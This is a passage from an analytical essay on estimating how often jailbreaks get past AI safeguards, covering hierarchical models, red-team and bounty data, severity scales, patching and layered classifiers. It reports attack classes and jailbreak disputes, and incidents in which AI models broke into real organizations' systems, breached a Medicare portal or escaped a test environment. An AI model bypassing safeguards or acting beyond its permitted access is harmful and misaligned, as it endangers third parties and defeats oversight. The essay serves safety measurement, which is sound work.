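Here μ is the overall level, Mₘ is the effect of AI model m, C꜀ is the effect of attack class c, and Rᵣ is the effect of red-teamer r. The last term, an interaction, allows a model to be unusually weak against a particular class. The analyst assumes that each kind of effect comes from a bell curve centred on zero, puts a prior on each curve's standard deviation, and estimates it from the data. Small standard deviations mean strong pooling. Effects add on this scale, so they multiply the odds of a bypass; an effect of 0.7, for example, doubles the odds.

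Franco's data show why the interaction matters. Against Claude Fable 5, adaptive search succeeded 5.0% of the time and a single persuasive rewording 0.42%, an odds ratio of 12.5. Against the later Fable 5.1, adaptive search succeeded 8.75% of the time. An analyst who had only that result for Fable 5.1 and assumed the same odds ratio would predict a 0.8% success rate for persuasive rewording. The measured rate was 7.6%, about ten times higher.

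The red-teamer effect can separate a tester's skill from a safeguard's weakness only if some testers attack more than one model. Franco used one AI model to write the attacks on Fable 5 and a newer one to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. Part of the jump in persuasion may therefore come from a better attacker, and we can't determine how much from these results alone, whatever statistical model we use.

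### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduced a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models to AI evaluations. The paper applied it to capability tests, where a benchmark corresponds to an attack class and a correct answer corresponds to a bypass. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated success rate was 47% (interval 44–49%) on 1,257 coding questions and 84% (83–85%) on 6,768 reasoning questions. An average over all questions would be about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning, whereas the hierarchical model put the overall level midway between the two domains.

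A developer should be wary of copying the priors. Most of the priors for the spread between groups put 95% probability on a standard deviation below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, which would leave most groups with odds within a factor of 1.5 of the average. The odds for coding and reasoning differed by a factor of about six, but data from thousands of questions outweighed the prior. Attack classes can differ far more. For Claude Fable 5, the odds for adaptive search were about 146 times those for fixed disguises. If a dangerous class had only a few attempts, such a tight prior would pull its estimate much too far towards the average.

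Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two groups as performing equally well if the narrower credible interval lies wholly inside the wider one. But a group with few tests has a wide interval, which can contain the other group's interval even when the groups differ. Without pooling, five failed attacks with images give an interval from 0.4% to 46%, which contains the interval for role play (0.8% to 5.0%). Under this rule the two classes would count as equal, but five attacks are too few to show that.

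The third test in the paper is closest to a red team's problem. Four AI models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with ten repeats per task at various levels of reasoning effort. This gave 11,650 observations. On most tasks, an AI model either always succeeded or always failed. A statistical model with a separate success rate for each task predicted the data better than one without.

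*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods: ordinary intervals, resampling of single items and resampling of whole groups. The two methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates that could suggest false differences between models. Resampling whole groups accounted for the grouping, but its estimates changed a lot with the amount of data. The hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning effort helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. The study also reports that hierarchical models had lower bias on question-and-answer benchmarks, which is better evidence for them than stability, since an estimate that ignored the data would be perfectly stable.

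Ignoring the structure can make intervals very unreliable. In simulations for *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), intervals based only on the variation between repeated runs contained the true overall score just 17% of the time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives separate terms for this run-to-run noise and for differences between tasks, so a tester can see whether more repeats or more tasks would help.

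### Jailbreaks across languages and images

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, May 2026) applied the log-odds model to safeguards. The researchers sent 363 adversarial scenarios to four AI models in English and Mexican Spanish, each with and without an image. Nine native speakers of each language rated every answer in that language, producing 52,272 ratings. An attack counted as a success if the rater scored the answer above the lowest level on a five-point harm scale, so the success rates include many mild failures. The researchers estimated the effects of the AI model, language, use of images and attack technique, and partially pooled the effects of individual prompts and raters.

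The choice of prompts mattered about as much as the choice of AI model. The prompt effects had a standard deviation of 1.74, so a prompt one standard deviation above average had 5.7 times the average prompt's odds of success. The raw odds of success against the weakest model, Pixtral Large (41.2% success), were 5.5 times those against the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (11.3%). A benchmark with different prompts could easily have produced quite different rates.

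The weakest model differed by language. Attacks on Pixtral Large succeeded 50.5% of the time in English and 32.0% in Spanish, compared with 31.2% and 35.6% for Qwen Omni. The odds of success were also less than half as high in Spanish as in English for role play, but 58% higher for harmful images. Pooling the two languages without an interaction term would have hidden both changes.

Different people rated the two languages, so part of the gap could come from the raters. Ford and colleagues reply that stricter or more lenient raters would have moved every model in the same direction. That argument defends the reversal in the ranking well, but the exact size of each change less well. Their analysis also doesn't model differences between the 26 red-teamers who wrote the prompts, so it can't estimate how much the results would differ with new red-teamers.

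### When a class does not belong

Cancer researchers have the same problem with basket trials, which test one drug on patients who have different diseases but share a genetic marker. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2023) explains that sharing information between the groups makes estimates for small groups more precise but can also bias them and inflate error rates. The shared marker is a biological reason to expect similar responses, whereas attack classes have only the safeguards in common, and a classifier trained on text may not help against attacks that use images.

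Suppose a red team tries a sixth class of attack and succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts, a rate of 60%. With the shared prior of mean 3% and strength 50, the estimate is 19%, because the prior counts as much as 50 attempts and the test has only 20. Pooling therefore lowers the estimate to about a third of the observed rate, which makes an alarming result look much less serious.

Mixing in a vague prior, as in the robust prior for a single rate, avoids this. Medical statisticians call the version for several groups the exchangeability–nonexchangeability model. Each class's rate comes from the common distribution with some probability, say 90%, and otherwise has its own vague prior. Twelve bypasses in 20 attempts are about a million times as probable under a flat prior as under the common one, so the model stops pooling that class and estimates 59%. For images, with five attempts and no bypasses,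 the mixture raises the estimate only from 2.7% to 3.0%. It therefore doesn't protect against an outlier that testers have barely tested.

Heavy tails work similarly in the log-odds model. A bell curve gives an effect at least five standard deviations from the centre a probability of less than one in a million, so the model can pull the estimate for an unusual class strongly towards the others. If the analyst uses a t distribution with three degrees of freedom instead, the same probability is about 1.5%, and the estimate can stay close to what the data for that class suggest.

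Analysts can also add covariates, which are known features of the attack classes that help predict their success rates. Franco's two adaptive techniques succeeded against Claude Fable 5 at similar rates, 5.0% and 4.7%, though the second test covered only about half of the topics. Fixed disguises succeeded 0.04% of the time. An analyst could therefore reasonably treat a new adaptive attack as exchangeable with other adaptive attacks, but not with a new disguise. *Covariate Adjustment in Basket Trials Borrowing Information Across Subgroups* (Ren, Robertson and Zheng, 2026) combines covariates with hierarchical models for small groups of patients. With only five attack classes, a model can support at most one covariate, which the analyst has to choose before seeing the results.

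Another approach uses the data to set how much to share. Zheng and Wason (2020), in *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial*, measure how much two groups' results differ and share less between groups that differ more. This works poorly for the classes with the fewest attempts, which need sharing most, because five attempts are too few to show whether image attacks resemble role-play attacks.

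### Rates that split into two groups

Even within one class, some requests may get through often and others never. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests to a small open model, with a classifier screening the requests. The 4.4% of attempts that succeeded were all on ten requests, which therefore got through 44% of the time on average. A beta distribution can't have one peak at zero and another at, say, 40%. It suits the GAIA tasks, most of which a model either always passes or always fails, because it has peaks at 0 and 100% when both of its parameters are below 1.

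The misfit matters most when attackers can retry. Under a beta distribution no request has a bypass rate of exactly zero, so every request eventually fails if the attacker tries often enough. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes a mixture in which a share π of requests is unbreakable and the rest follow a beta distribution. The share of requests that fall within N attempts is then

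(1 − π) × (1 − average of (1 − θ)ᴺ)

where θ is the bypass rate of a breakable request. Suppose the breakable requests have a mean rate of 5% and a strength of ten attempts. Without any unbreakable requests, about 90% would fall within 1,000 attempts. If 60% are unbreakable, only 36% would, and the figure could never exceed 40%.

π is hard to estimate. A request that has resisted 1,000 attempts may be unbreakable, or it may have a bypass rate of one in 10,000, and the test can hardly distinguish the two. A developer who assumes a large π is assuming, without support from the data, that the damage is limited. A request that is unbreakable with the testers' attack may also be breakable with a different one.

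### An attacker who picks the weakest class

The five estimates in the worked example average 2.9%, but an attacker who knows which class works best can use that class alone. The chance of at least one bypass is 45% if the attacker makes four attempts in each class, and 73% if all 20 attempts are long conversations.

Partial pooling can make this problem worse. It reduces the average error across classes by pulling extreme estimates towards the middle, which can make the weakest class look stronger than it is. If the true rate for long conversations is 10%, the pooled estimate of 6.8% is too low for the class attackers will target. Developers should therefore report both the pooled and unpooled estimates for the weakest class.

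The developer also can't be certain that long conversations are the weakest class, since there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that images have a higher bypass rate. To allow for this, the analyst can repeatedly draw a set of five rates from the posterior and record the highest rate in each set. In the example, these highest rates average about 7.0%, slightly above the estimate for long conversations. The difference grows with the number of poorly tested classes, because any of them might be the weakest.

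An attacker can also combine classes of attack, because different attacks often work on different requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested three variants of one attack on the small open model Mistral-7B. The best variant alone succeeded on 69% of requests, while trying all three succeeded on 88%. The paper proposes reporting this combined figure, which it calls union coverage, and how much success varies between variants.

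### Classes nobody has tested

A hierarchical model can also predict the rate for a class with no data, by drawing it from the common distribution. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made the same kind of prediction for laboratory work. They gave 153 novices five tasks that together resemble making a virus, and let about half of them use AI models as well as the internet. Few participants finished the hardest tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

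Separate estimates for each task would have been very uncertain, so the researchers fitted a partial-pooling model after the trial. It predicted that AI help would multiply the success rate on a new task of the same kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), compared with an estimate of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for the three core tasks. The interval for the new task is hardly wider in relative terms, which is surprising because nobody has tested that task. It is trustworthy only if the new task resembles the five tested ones, and five tasks give little evidence about how much tasks can differ.

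New attack classes are harder to predict than new laboratory tasks because the attack classes are not a random sample. People keep using and publicizing a new method because it works, and attackers look for new methods when the old ones stop working. A new class is therefore likely to have a higher bypass rate than the common distribution predicts.

The remedy is to set aside a reserve for unseen classes. Let q be the share of future attempts that will use a class outside the test, and u the bypass rate of such a class. The overall rate is then

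(1 − q) × (rate for known classes) + q × u

If q is 5%, u is 40% and the known classes average 2.9%, the overall rate is 4.8%. The unseen classes contribute two percentage points of that, or about two fifths. The product q × u is one way to estimate ν, the rate of bypasses by methods outside the test.

A developer could base u on how earlier classes performed when they first appeared, before anyone had patched the safeguards against them. The developer could estimate q with a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Under this formula, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the share of past observations whose kind has appeared only once. If reviewers sort 500 recorded attempts by method and 25 of them used a method that appears nowhere else in the record, q is about 5%.

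This estimate is probably too low. It counts only the attempts that monitoring caught, and new methods are the hardest to recognize. It also assumes that future attempts will be like past ones, although attackers switch to new methods when the old ones fail. Any sign that attackers have changed their methods is a reason to raise q immediately, even before the recorded attempts show the change.

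## What can be learned from incidents

A developer may report a year without any known misuse of its model, but several very different situations would produce the same report.

### From attempt to recorded incident

Before a harmful act enters the record, somebody must attempt it, get past the safeguards and receive enough help from the model to carry it out. Somebody else must then notice the act, trace it to the model and report it. The expected number of recorded incidents in a year is therefore a product:

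μ = N × p × c × d × r

Here N is the number of attempts and p is the bypass rate in actual use. The chance that the model's help suffices for the attacker to cause harm is c, the chance that somebody detects the harm and connects it with the model is d, and the chance that they report it is r. If incidents are rare and independent, their number follows the Poisson formula, so the chance of recording none is exp(−μ). (For a record that counts bypasses whether or not they led to harm, c drops out.)

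The invented figures below describe five situations that a developer might be in.

| Situation | N | p | c | d | r | Harmful acts expected | Chance that none is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 0.5 | 82% |
| Weak attackers | 10,000 | 5% | 0.1% | 50% | 80% | 0.5 | 82% |
| Few attackers | 20 | 5% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 0.5 | 82% |
| Poor detection | 10,000 | 5% | 10% | 1% | 40% | 50 | 82% |
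| Weak safeguards, good detection | 10,000 | 5% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 50 | 2 in a billion |

A quiet year rules out the last situation, but it is equally probable under the other four. The likelihood ratio between any two of those four is 1, so the developer's odds between them stay the same as in the prior. More quiet years wouldn't change those odds either. The record only provides information about the product μ, so the developer needs other evidence to distinguish its factors.

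The difference matters when c rises. Suppose a more capable model raises c to 10% for the weak attackers. They already bypass the safeguards 500 times a year, so the expected number of harmful acts rises from 0.5 to 50 a year. With strong safeguards, even raising c to 100% would increase the expected number to only one a year.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew this distinction when it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. That danger differs from misuse by people, but the same reasoning applies. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or training. They called the company's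 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would reveal a higher risk. In the formula's terms, they thought c was small but did not settle the values of p and d. This kind of reassurance does not last long, because developers make their models more capable with every release.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues separately that Anthropic's models lack strong covert capabilities and that other measures would probably prevent catastrophic harm. It lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Separating the arguments in any safety record this way would help readers see which part the next model will weaken.

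### Incidents nobody notices

After a year with no reported incidents, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 on μ. The bound on harmful acts is 3/(d × r), which is 7.5 if people detect half of the acts and report 80% of those they detect. With the poor detection in the table, the bound is 750.

Developers seldom measure d, but Anthropic learned in 2026 that one of its searches had missed an incident. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and broke into a real organization's systems. Anthropic had found them by searching about 141,000 old transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that this search missed some transcripts containing a fourth incident, from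 January. Staff came across those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

None of the four incidents was a bypass, because the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards and the testers had told them they were in a simulation. But the case shows how detection can fail even in a company's own logs, where it should be easiest. The first search missed one of the four known incidents because staff were wrong about which transcripts to search.

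The larger search found all four known incidents again. With a flat prior, four successes out of four give an estimated detection rate of 83%, with a 95% probability that the true rate is above 55%. Both figures are generous because the staff already knew what those incidents looked like, and incidents that nobody has found may also be harder to find.

Bypasses are even harder to detect, because the classifier that blocks attacks is often also the system that flags them for review, so an attack that gets past it has already evaded one detector. Suppose the logs contain 996 blocked attempts and 4 bypasses, an apparent bypass rate of 0.4%. If monitoring catches 90% of blocked attempts but only 20% of bypasses, there were actually about 1,107 blocked attempts and 20 bypasses. The true bypass rate is then about 1.8%, more than four times the apparent rate.

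Blocked attempts and harmless bypasses are still worth recording. Safety engineers call such events near misses, and they are far more common than disasters. In the example, the 996 blocked attempts rule out the explanation that hardly anybody tried. Near misses can also help estimate c, since reviewers can see what the attackers wanted and judge whether they could have used it. However, a rise in near misses could come from more attackers, better monitoring or a change in what reviewers count, so it doesn't by itself show that safeguards are getting worse.

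An analyst also needs to know whether the safeguards were on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that contractors used Anthropic's models for 11 months without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. If those conversations led to no harm, the classifiers were not the reason. The lack of harm also wouldn't show that the classifiers are unnecessary, because paid contractors are probably much less dangerous than the people the classifiers are meant to stop.

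### Reports that arrive late

Some incidents are reported months after they happen. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A government count of such incidents in August would have missed this one. The agent was misbehaving rather than serving an attacker, but reports of misuse can be just as slow.

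Delays in learning about incidents make recent months look better than they were. Suppose ten incidents happen every quarter, all eventually become known, and the delay is exponentially distributed with a mean of three months. At the end of the year, the record would on average show the following.

| Quarter | Incidents that happened | Incidents known at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9.7 |
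| Second | 10 | 9.1 |
| Third | 10 | 7.7 |
| Fourth | 10 | 3.7 |

The developer could easily believe that its safeguards had improved by more than half since the spring. Epidemiologists face the same problem during an outbreak, and they correct for it by dividing each count by the share of cases they expect to have heard about. Here, dividing 3.7 by 0.37 gives the correct count of 10. If only two incidents are known from the last quarter, the correction gives 5.4, but an estimate based on two events has a relative error of about 70% however good the correction is.

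Detection delays are hard to estimate because the incidents with the longest delays are still missing from the data. An average based only on cases that surfaced within three months would be below three months, and it would exclude Anthropic's January incident, which the company took about seven months to find.

Slow detection can also mean that some misuse is never detected, because the records may be deleted first. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to help it find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It deletes nearly all of this data afterwards. If misuse took three months to notice on average, with the same exponential distribution, reviewers would notice only 28% of cases while the full conversation was still available.

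### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The release of Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to compare an incident with earlier tests. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that pass risky requests about cybersecurity to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A version without those cyber safeguards, Mythos 5, went only to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic said in the announcement that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing.

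Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that participants made about 100,000 attempts, which the company believed corresponded to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They attacked Opus 4.8, protected by safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, and found two task-specific jailbreaks, each of which got the model to complete one of the simpler tasks. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions and no successful jailbreak. Participants lacked the programmatic access needed to automate their attacks heavily and could not rewind a conversation after a block, two restrictions that real attackers may not face.

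Some specialists got further. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that drew answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. They were still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned against using the time it took to judge relative robustness, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting an earlier attack to the launch version of the safeguards and used it to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser.

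To estimate how surprising a universal jailbreak would have been after launch, we assume that attackers spent 10,000 hours on the model and were as skilled as the bounty participants. The actual time is unknown. With a flat prior, the predictive formula for a clean test gives a 9% chance of no universal jailbreak (1,000/11,000). The Jeffreys prior gives 30%, because its shape parameter of ½ means taking the square root of that fraction. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had cited thousands of hours of red-teaming by governments and other organizations. If the clean record were 3,000 hours long instead of 1,000, the chance would be 23% with the flat prior and 48% with the Jeffreys prior.

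These are the chances that nobody finds a universal jailbreak. The chance that none becomes public is higher if some finders don't disclose theirs. If only one in ten became public, 10,000 hours would count as 1,000 hours of visible testing, and the chance of seeing no public jailbreak after a clean 1,000-hour test would be 50% or 71%. A lack of public reports after release is therefore much weaker evidence than a clean bounty of the same length, because bounty participants are paid to report what they find.

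SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator soon posted screenshots and claimed to have "liberated" the model. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already publicly available. It also argued that persuading a model to keep answering after a refusal doesn't defeat the separate classifiers, and said that a review of recent usage had found no dangerous bypass.

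An analyst can weight a disputed claim by the probability that it was a real bypass. If there is a 20% chance, after considering all the evidence, that it was a real universal jailbreak, it counts as a fifth of one. Using only the bounty hours and a flat prior, this would raise the estimated rate from 1.0 to 1.2 per thousand hours. The harder problem is that Pliny and Anthropic appear to have used different scoring rules, so they could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a bypass occurred.

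Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again on July 1.

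Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and all eight models the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. According to Anthropic, the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which the classifiers block as a safety margin around the requests that matter most. The company also stated that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

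Amazon's report therefore doesn't contradict the claim made at launch, which counted only universal jailbreaks. The right comparison is with the two task-specific jailbreaks in the same bounty. Given two in 1,000 hours, the predictive formula puts the chance of no narrow bypass in the next 10,000 hours at less than 0.1% with a flat prior and about 0.25% with the Jeffreys prior. One should expect 25 to 30 of them. (The comparison is rough, since the bounty tasks were more clearly offensive than most of what Amazon's researchers obtained.)

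A report of one narrow bypass was thus almost certain whether the safeguards were good or mediocre. Suppose good safeguards allow one such bypass per thousand hours and mediocre ones allow five. Over 10,000 hours, the chance of at least one bypass is above 99.99% in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is practically 1. Knowing the number of bypasses would help to distinguish the two cases. The UK AI Security Institute's partial success was stronger evidence about universal jailbreaks, and it was in the system card three days before the directive.

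The government took the report much more seriously than Anthropic did. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity. In late June, OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, reportedly because of similar concerns.

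I think Anthropic has the better argument about what the Amazon report showed. If eight other models produce the same exploit, an attacker gains very little by getting it from Fable 5. But this comparison covers only the outputs in the report, not what the same technique would have produced against harder targets, where Fable 5's underlying model is far ahead of the others. Officials had three days and no common scale to judge that question, so they had some reason for caution.

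### Severity

After the episode, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

Four scores determine the level. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and breadth measures how many different offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization depends on the effort and skill needed to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability on how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever the other scores. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines the level. Assessors may raise the level if they think it understates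 the danger, but may not lower it.

By Anthropic's account, the capability gain from the Amazon finding was at or near zero. The company that built the safeguards would often be the first to judge the gain, so the rule against lowering a level only stops the company from revising it down later, and doesn't prevent it from setting the level too low at first. An outsider could check the level by giving the same task to other models.

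The severity of a jailbreak also depends on when somebody assesses it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but it would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The discoverability score can rise just as quickly, from zero when a technique is confidential to the full score when it is public. An incident database should therefore record the date of each rating and the tools the assessor compared the jailbreak with, or old and new ratings won't be comparable.

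The simplest way to include severity is to give each severity level its own rate and weight the rates by harm. In the invented example below, a red team finds ten jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, and each level is five times as harmful as the one before. The first estimate treats the levels separately, with a Jeffreys prior for each. The second assumes that the chance of a jailbreak reaching the next level is the same at every level.

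| Level | Harm per jailbreak | Found | Rate, levels separate | Weighted harm | Rate, levels linked | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CJS-1 | 1 | 8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.25 | 8.3 |
| CJS-2 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 1.65 | 8.3 |
| CJS-3 | 25 | 0 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.41 | 10.3 |
| CJS-4 | 125 | 0 | 0.5 | 62.5 | 0.19 | 23.4 |
| Total | | 10 | 12 | 96 | 10.5 | 50 |

When the levels are estimated separately, 65% of the expected harm comes from the critical level, where the team found no jailbreaks. That part of the estimate comes entirely from the prior. Linking the levels uses the evidence that only two of the ten jailbreaks got beyond the first level and neither got any further. With a flat prior, the chance of moving up a level is then about 21%, and the estimated rate of critical jailbreaks falls by more than half.

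The constant chance is a strong assumption. Critical jailbreaks may be rarer than the pattern at lower levels suggests, because developers protect most heavily against the worst requests. They may also be more common, because one universal jailbreak can defeat the safeguards on all requests at once, skipping the intermediate levels. An analyst should report the total under both estimates and show how much of it comes from levels without any data.

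The meaning of a clean record also depends on which severity levels it covers. The system card for the later Claude Fable 5.1 states that Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". There could still have been any number of less severe jailbreaks. We also can't tell from this statement whether the safeguards improved on Fable 5's, because the earlier claim was about universal jailbreaks and a critical jailbreak need not be universal.

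### What a patch does to old data

Before redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The announcement doesn't include the number of attempts, but about 300 without a bypass would be enough to support this figure. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

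Blocking one technique provides little information about the others. If attackers have M techniques and technique j produces bypasses at a rate of λⱼ per hour, the overall rate is the sum of all the λⱼ. A perfect patch for technique j reduces that sum by only λⱼ.

Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s with reliability-growth models, which predict how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its faults. Jelinski and Moranda's 1972 model assumes that every fault causes failures at the same rate and that every fix works. Under these assumptions, patching one of 51 equally productive bypass techniques would reduce the bypass rate by 2%.

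Techniques are rarely equally productive. Suppose one produces 0.5 bypasses per thousand hours and 50 others produce 0.01 each, for a total of 1. Half the time, the first bypass that testers find will come from the productive technique. Patching whichever technique they find first will reduce the total rate by about 26% on average, but the second patch will usually achieve much less. Later models allow for such differences. Littlewood and Verrall's 1973 model also allows for fixes that make a program worse.

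One way to reuse old evidence after a patch is to delete the patched bypasses and keep all the hours. If a team found five bypasses in 1,000 hours and the developer fixed all five, the record would become zero in 1,000 hours. Whether this is reasonable depends on how often the team found the same technique.

If all five bypasses used one technique, the patch may have removed most of the danger. If they used five different techniques, there are probably many more. The Good–Turing formula also works here:

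remaining bypass rate ≈ (number of techniques that succeeded exactly once) / (hours of testing)

If the five successes used five different techniques, the estimated rate after perfectly patching all five is still 5 per thousand hours, so the patches hardly reduced the total. If one technique succeeded all five times, the estimate after patching it is 0, though the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 per thousand hours.

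The two task-specific jailbreaks in the Fable 5 bounty each relied on changes made for a particular question. If they count as two techniques, fixing both would leave the estimated rate of such jailbreaks unchanged at about 2 per thousand hours. With only two events, this estimate is very uncertain, but it is a better starting point than zero.

The formula requires testers to keep looking while the old techniques still work. If a developer patches each bypass as soon as it is found, or a bounty pays only for new techniques, every technique will appear to have succeeded once and the estimate will be too high. The developer then has to rely on whether the time between new discoveries is growing, which is the evidence that reliability-growth models use. To learn more from a test, the developer could keep the safeguards unchanged until the red team finishes and record every repeated success,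 but it should not leave a dangerous flaw open in a public product to get better statistics.

Attackers also respond to patches, whereas ordinary software users don't go looking for the next fault after a fix. Suppose attackers spend 40% of their time on a technique that a patch then blocks. They will probably move that time to other techniques. If their total effort stays the same and the other techniques keep their success rates, bypasses by those techniques will increase by two thirds, because the share of time spent on them rises from 60% to 100%. A reliability-growth model that ignores this shift will overestimate the benefit of the patch.

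Some updates deliberately make safeguards less strict. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier, retrained it to allow more harmless requests, and checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful ones. After such an update, attacks that the old classifier blocked only because it was too strict may succeed. A developer should therefore discount red-team results from before the update, for example with a power prior, and test again near the boundary it moved.

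### An incident can also reassure

An incident can give reasons to worry less as well as reasons to worry more. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, in an incident that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?*, the economist Tyler Cowen writes that the incident came sooner and was more dramatic than he had expected, which is a reason to worry more. But what he calls "inferior Chinese cyber-defense" seemed to work well, and as far as anyone could tell, nobody was harmed. Both are reasons to worry less. Cowen concludes that the net effect is indeterminate without further assumptions, and complains that few people paid attention to the reassuring parts.

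Likelihood ratios show what those assumptions have to be. Let the two hypotheses be that such AI agents are very dangerous or only moderately dangerous. Suppose a breakout this early is three times as probable if they are very dangerous, a successful defence is half as probable, and an absence of harm is also half as probable. Multiplying the ratios gives

3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

so the incident should slightly reduce concern. But the absence of harm may be largely a result of the successful defence, in which case multiplying by 0.5 twice counts much of the same evidence twice. Once one knows that the defence worked, the absence of harm might be 90% as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. The product is then 1.35, and the incident should slightly increase concern.

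The third ratio also depends on how hard people have looked for harm. Cowen wrote soon after the disclosure, before Anthropic had found its own incident from January. If no harm is known in the first week, the ratio should be close to 1, and the analyst can lower it as investigators finish their work.

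## Layered safeguards and the decision to act

An attacker usually has to get past several safeguards, such as an input classifier, refusal training and an output classifier. A developer that has tested each layer separately still has to estimate how often an attack gets past all of them, and decide whether that rate is high enough to justify acting.

### Two layers with a shared weakness

Suppose a company's input classifier and output classifier each let through 1% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of 1%, or one attack in 10,000, gets past both. But the two classifiers may miss the same attacks. If the company trained both on the same examples, for instance, neither may recognize a request written in an obscure code. Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure, as when a flood disables both a pump and its backup.

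The standard way to model this is the beta factor, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced (it has nothing to do with the beta distribution). It splits each component's failures into independent ones and ones whose cause disables the whole group. The beta factor, β, is the share of the second kind. For two layers, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes the calculation, which amounts to

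P(both fail) = q꜀ + (1 − q꜀) × q₁ × q₂

Here q꜀ is the probability of a common-cause failure, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each layer fails independently when there is no common cause. If a tenth of each classifier's failures have a common cause, q꜀ is 0.1% and q₁ and q₂ are each about 0.9%. The probability that both layers fail is then 0.108%, or about 1 in 925, and the common cause accounts for 92% of it.

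| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Attacks past both layers, each passing 1% | Each passing 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 30% | 1 in 328 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

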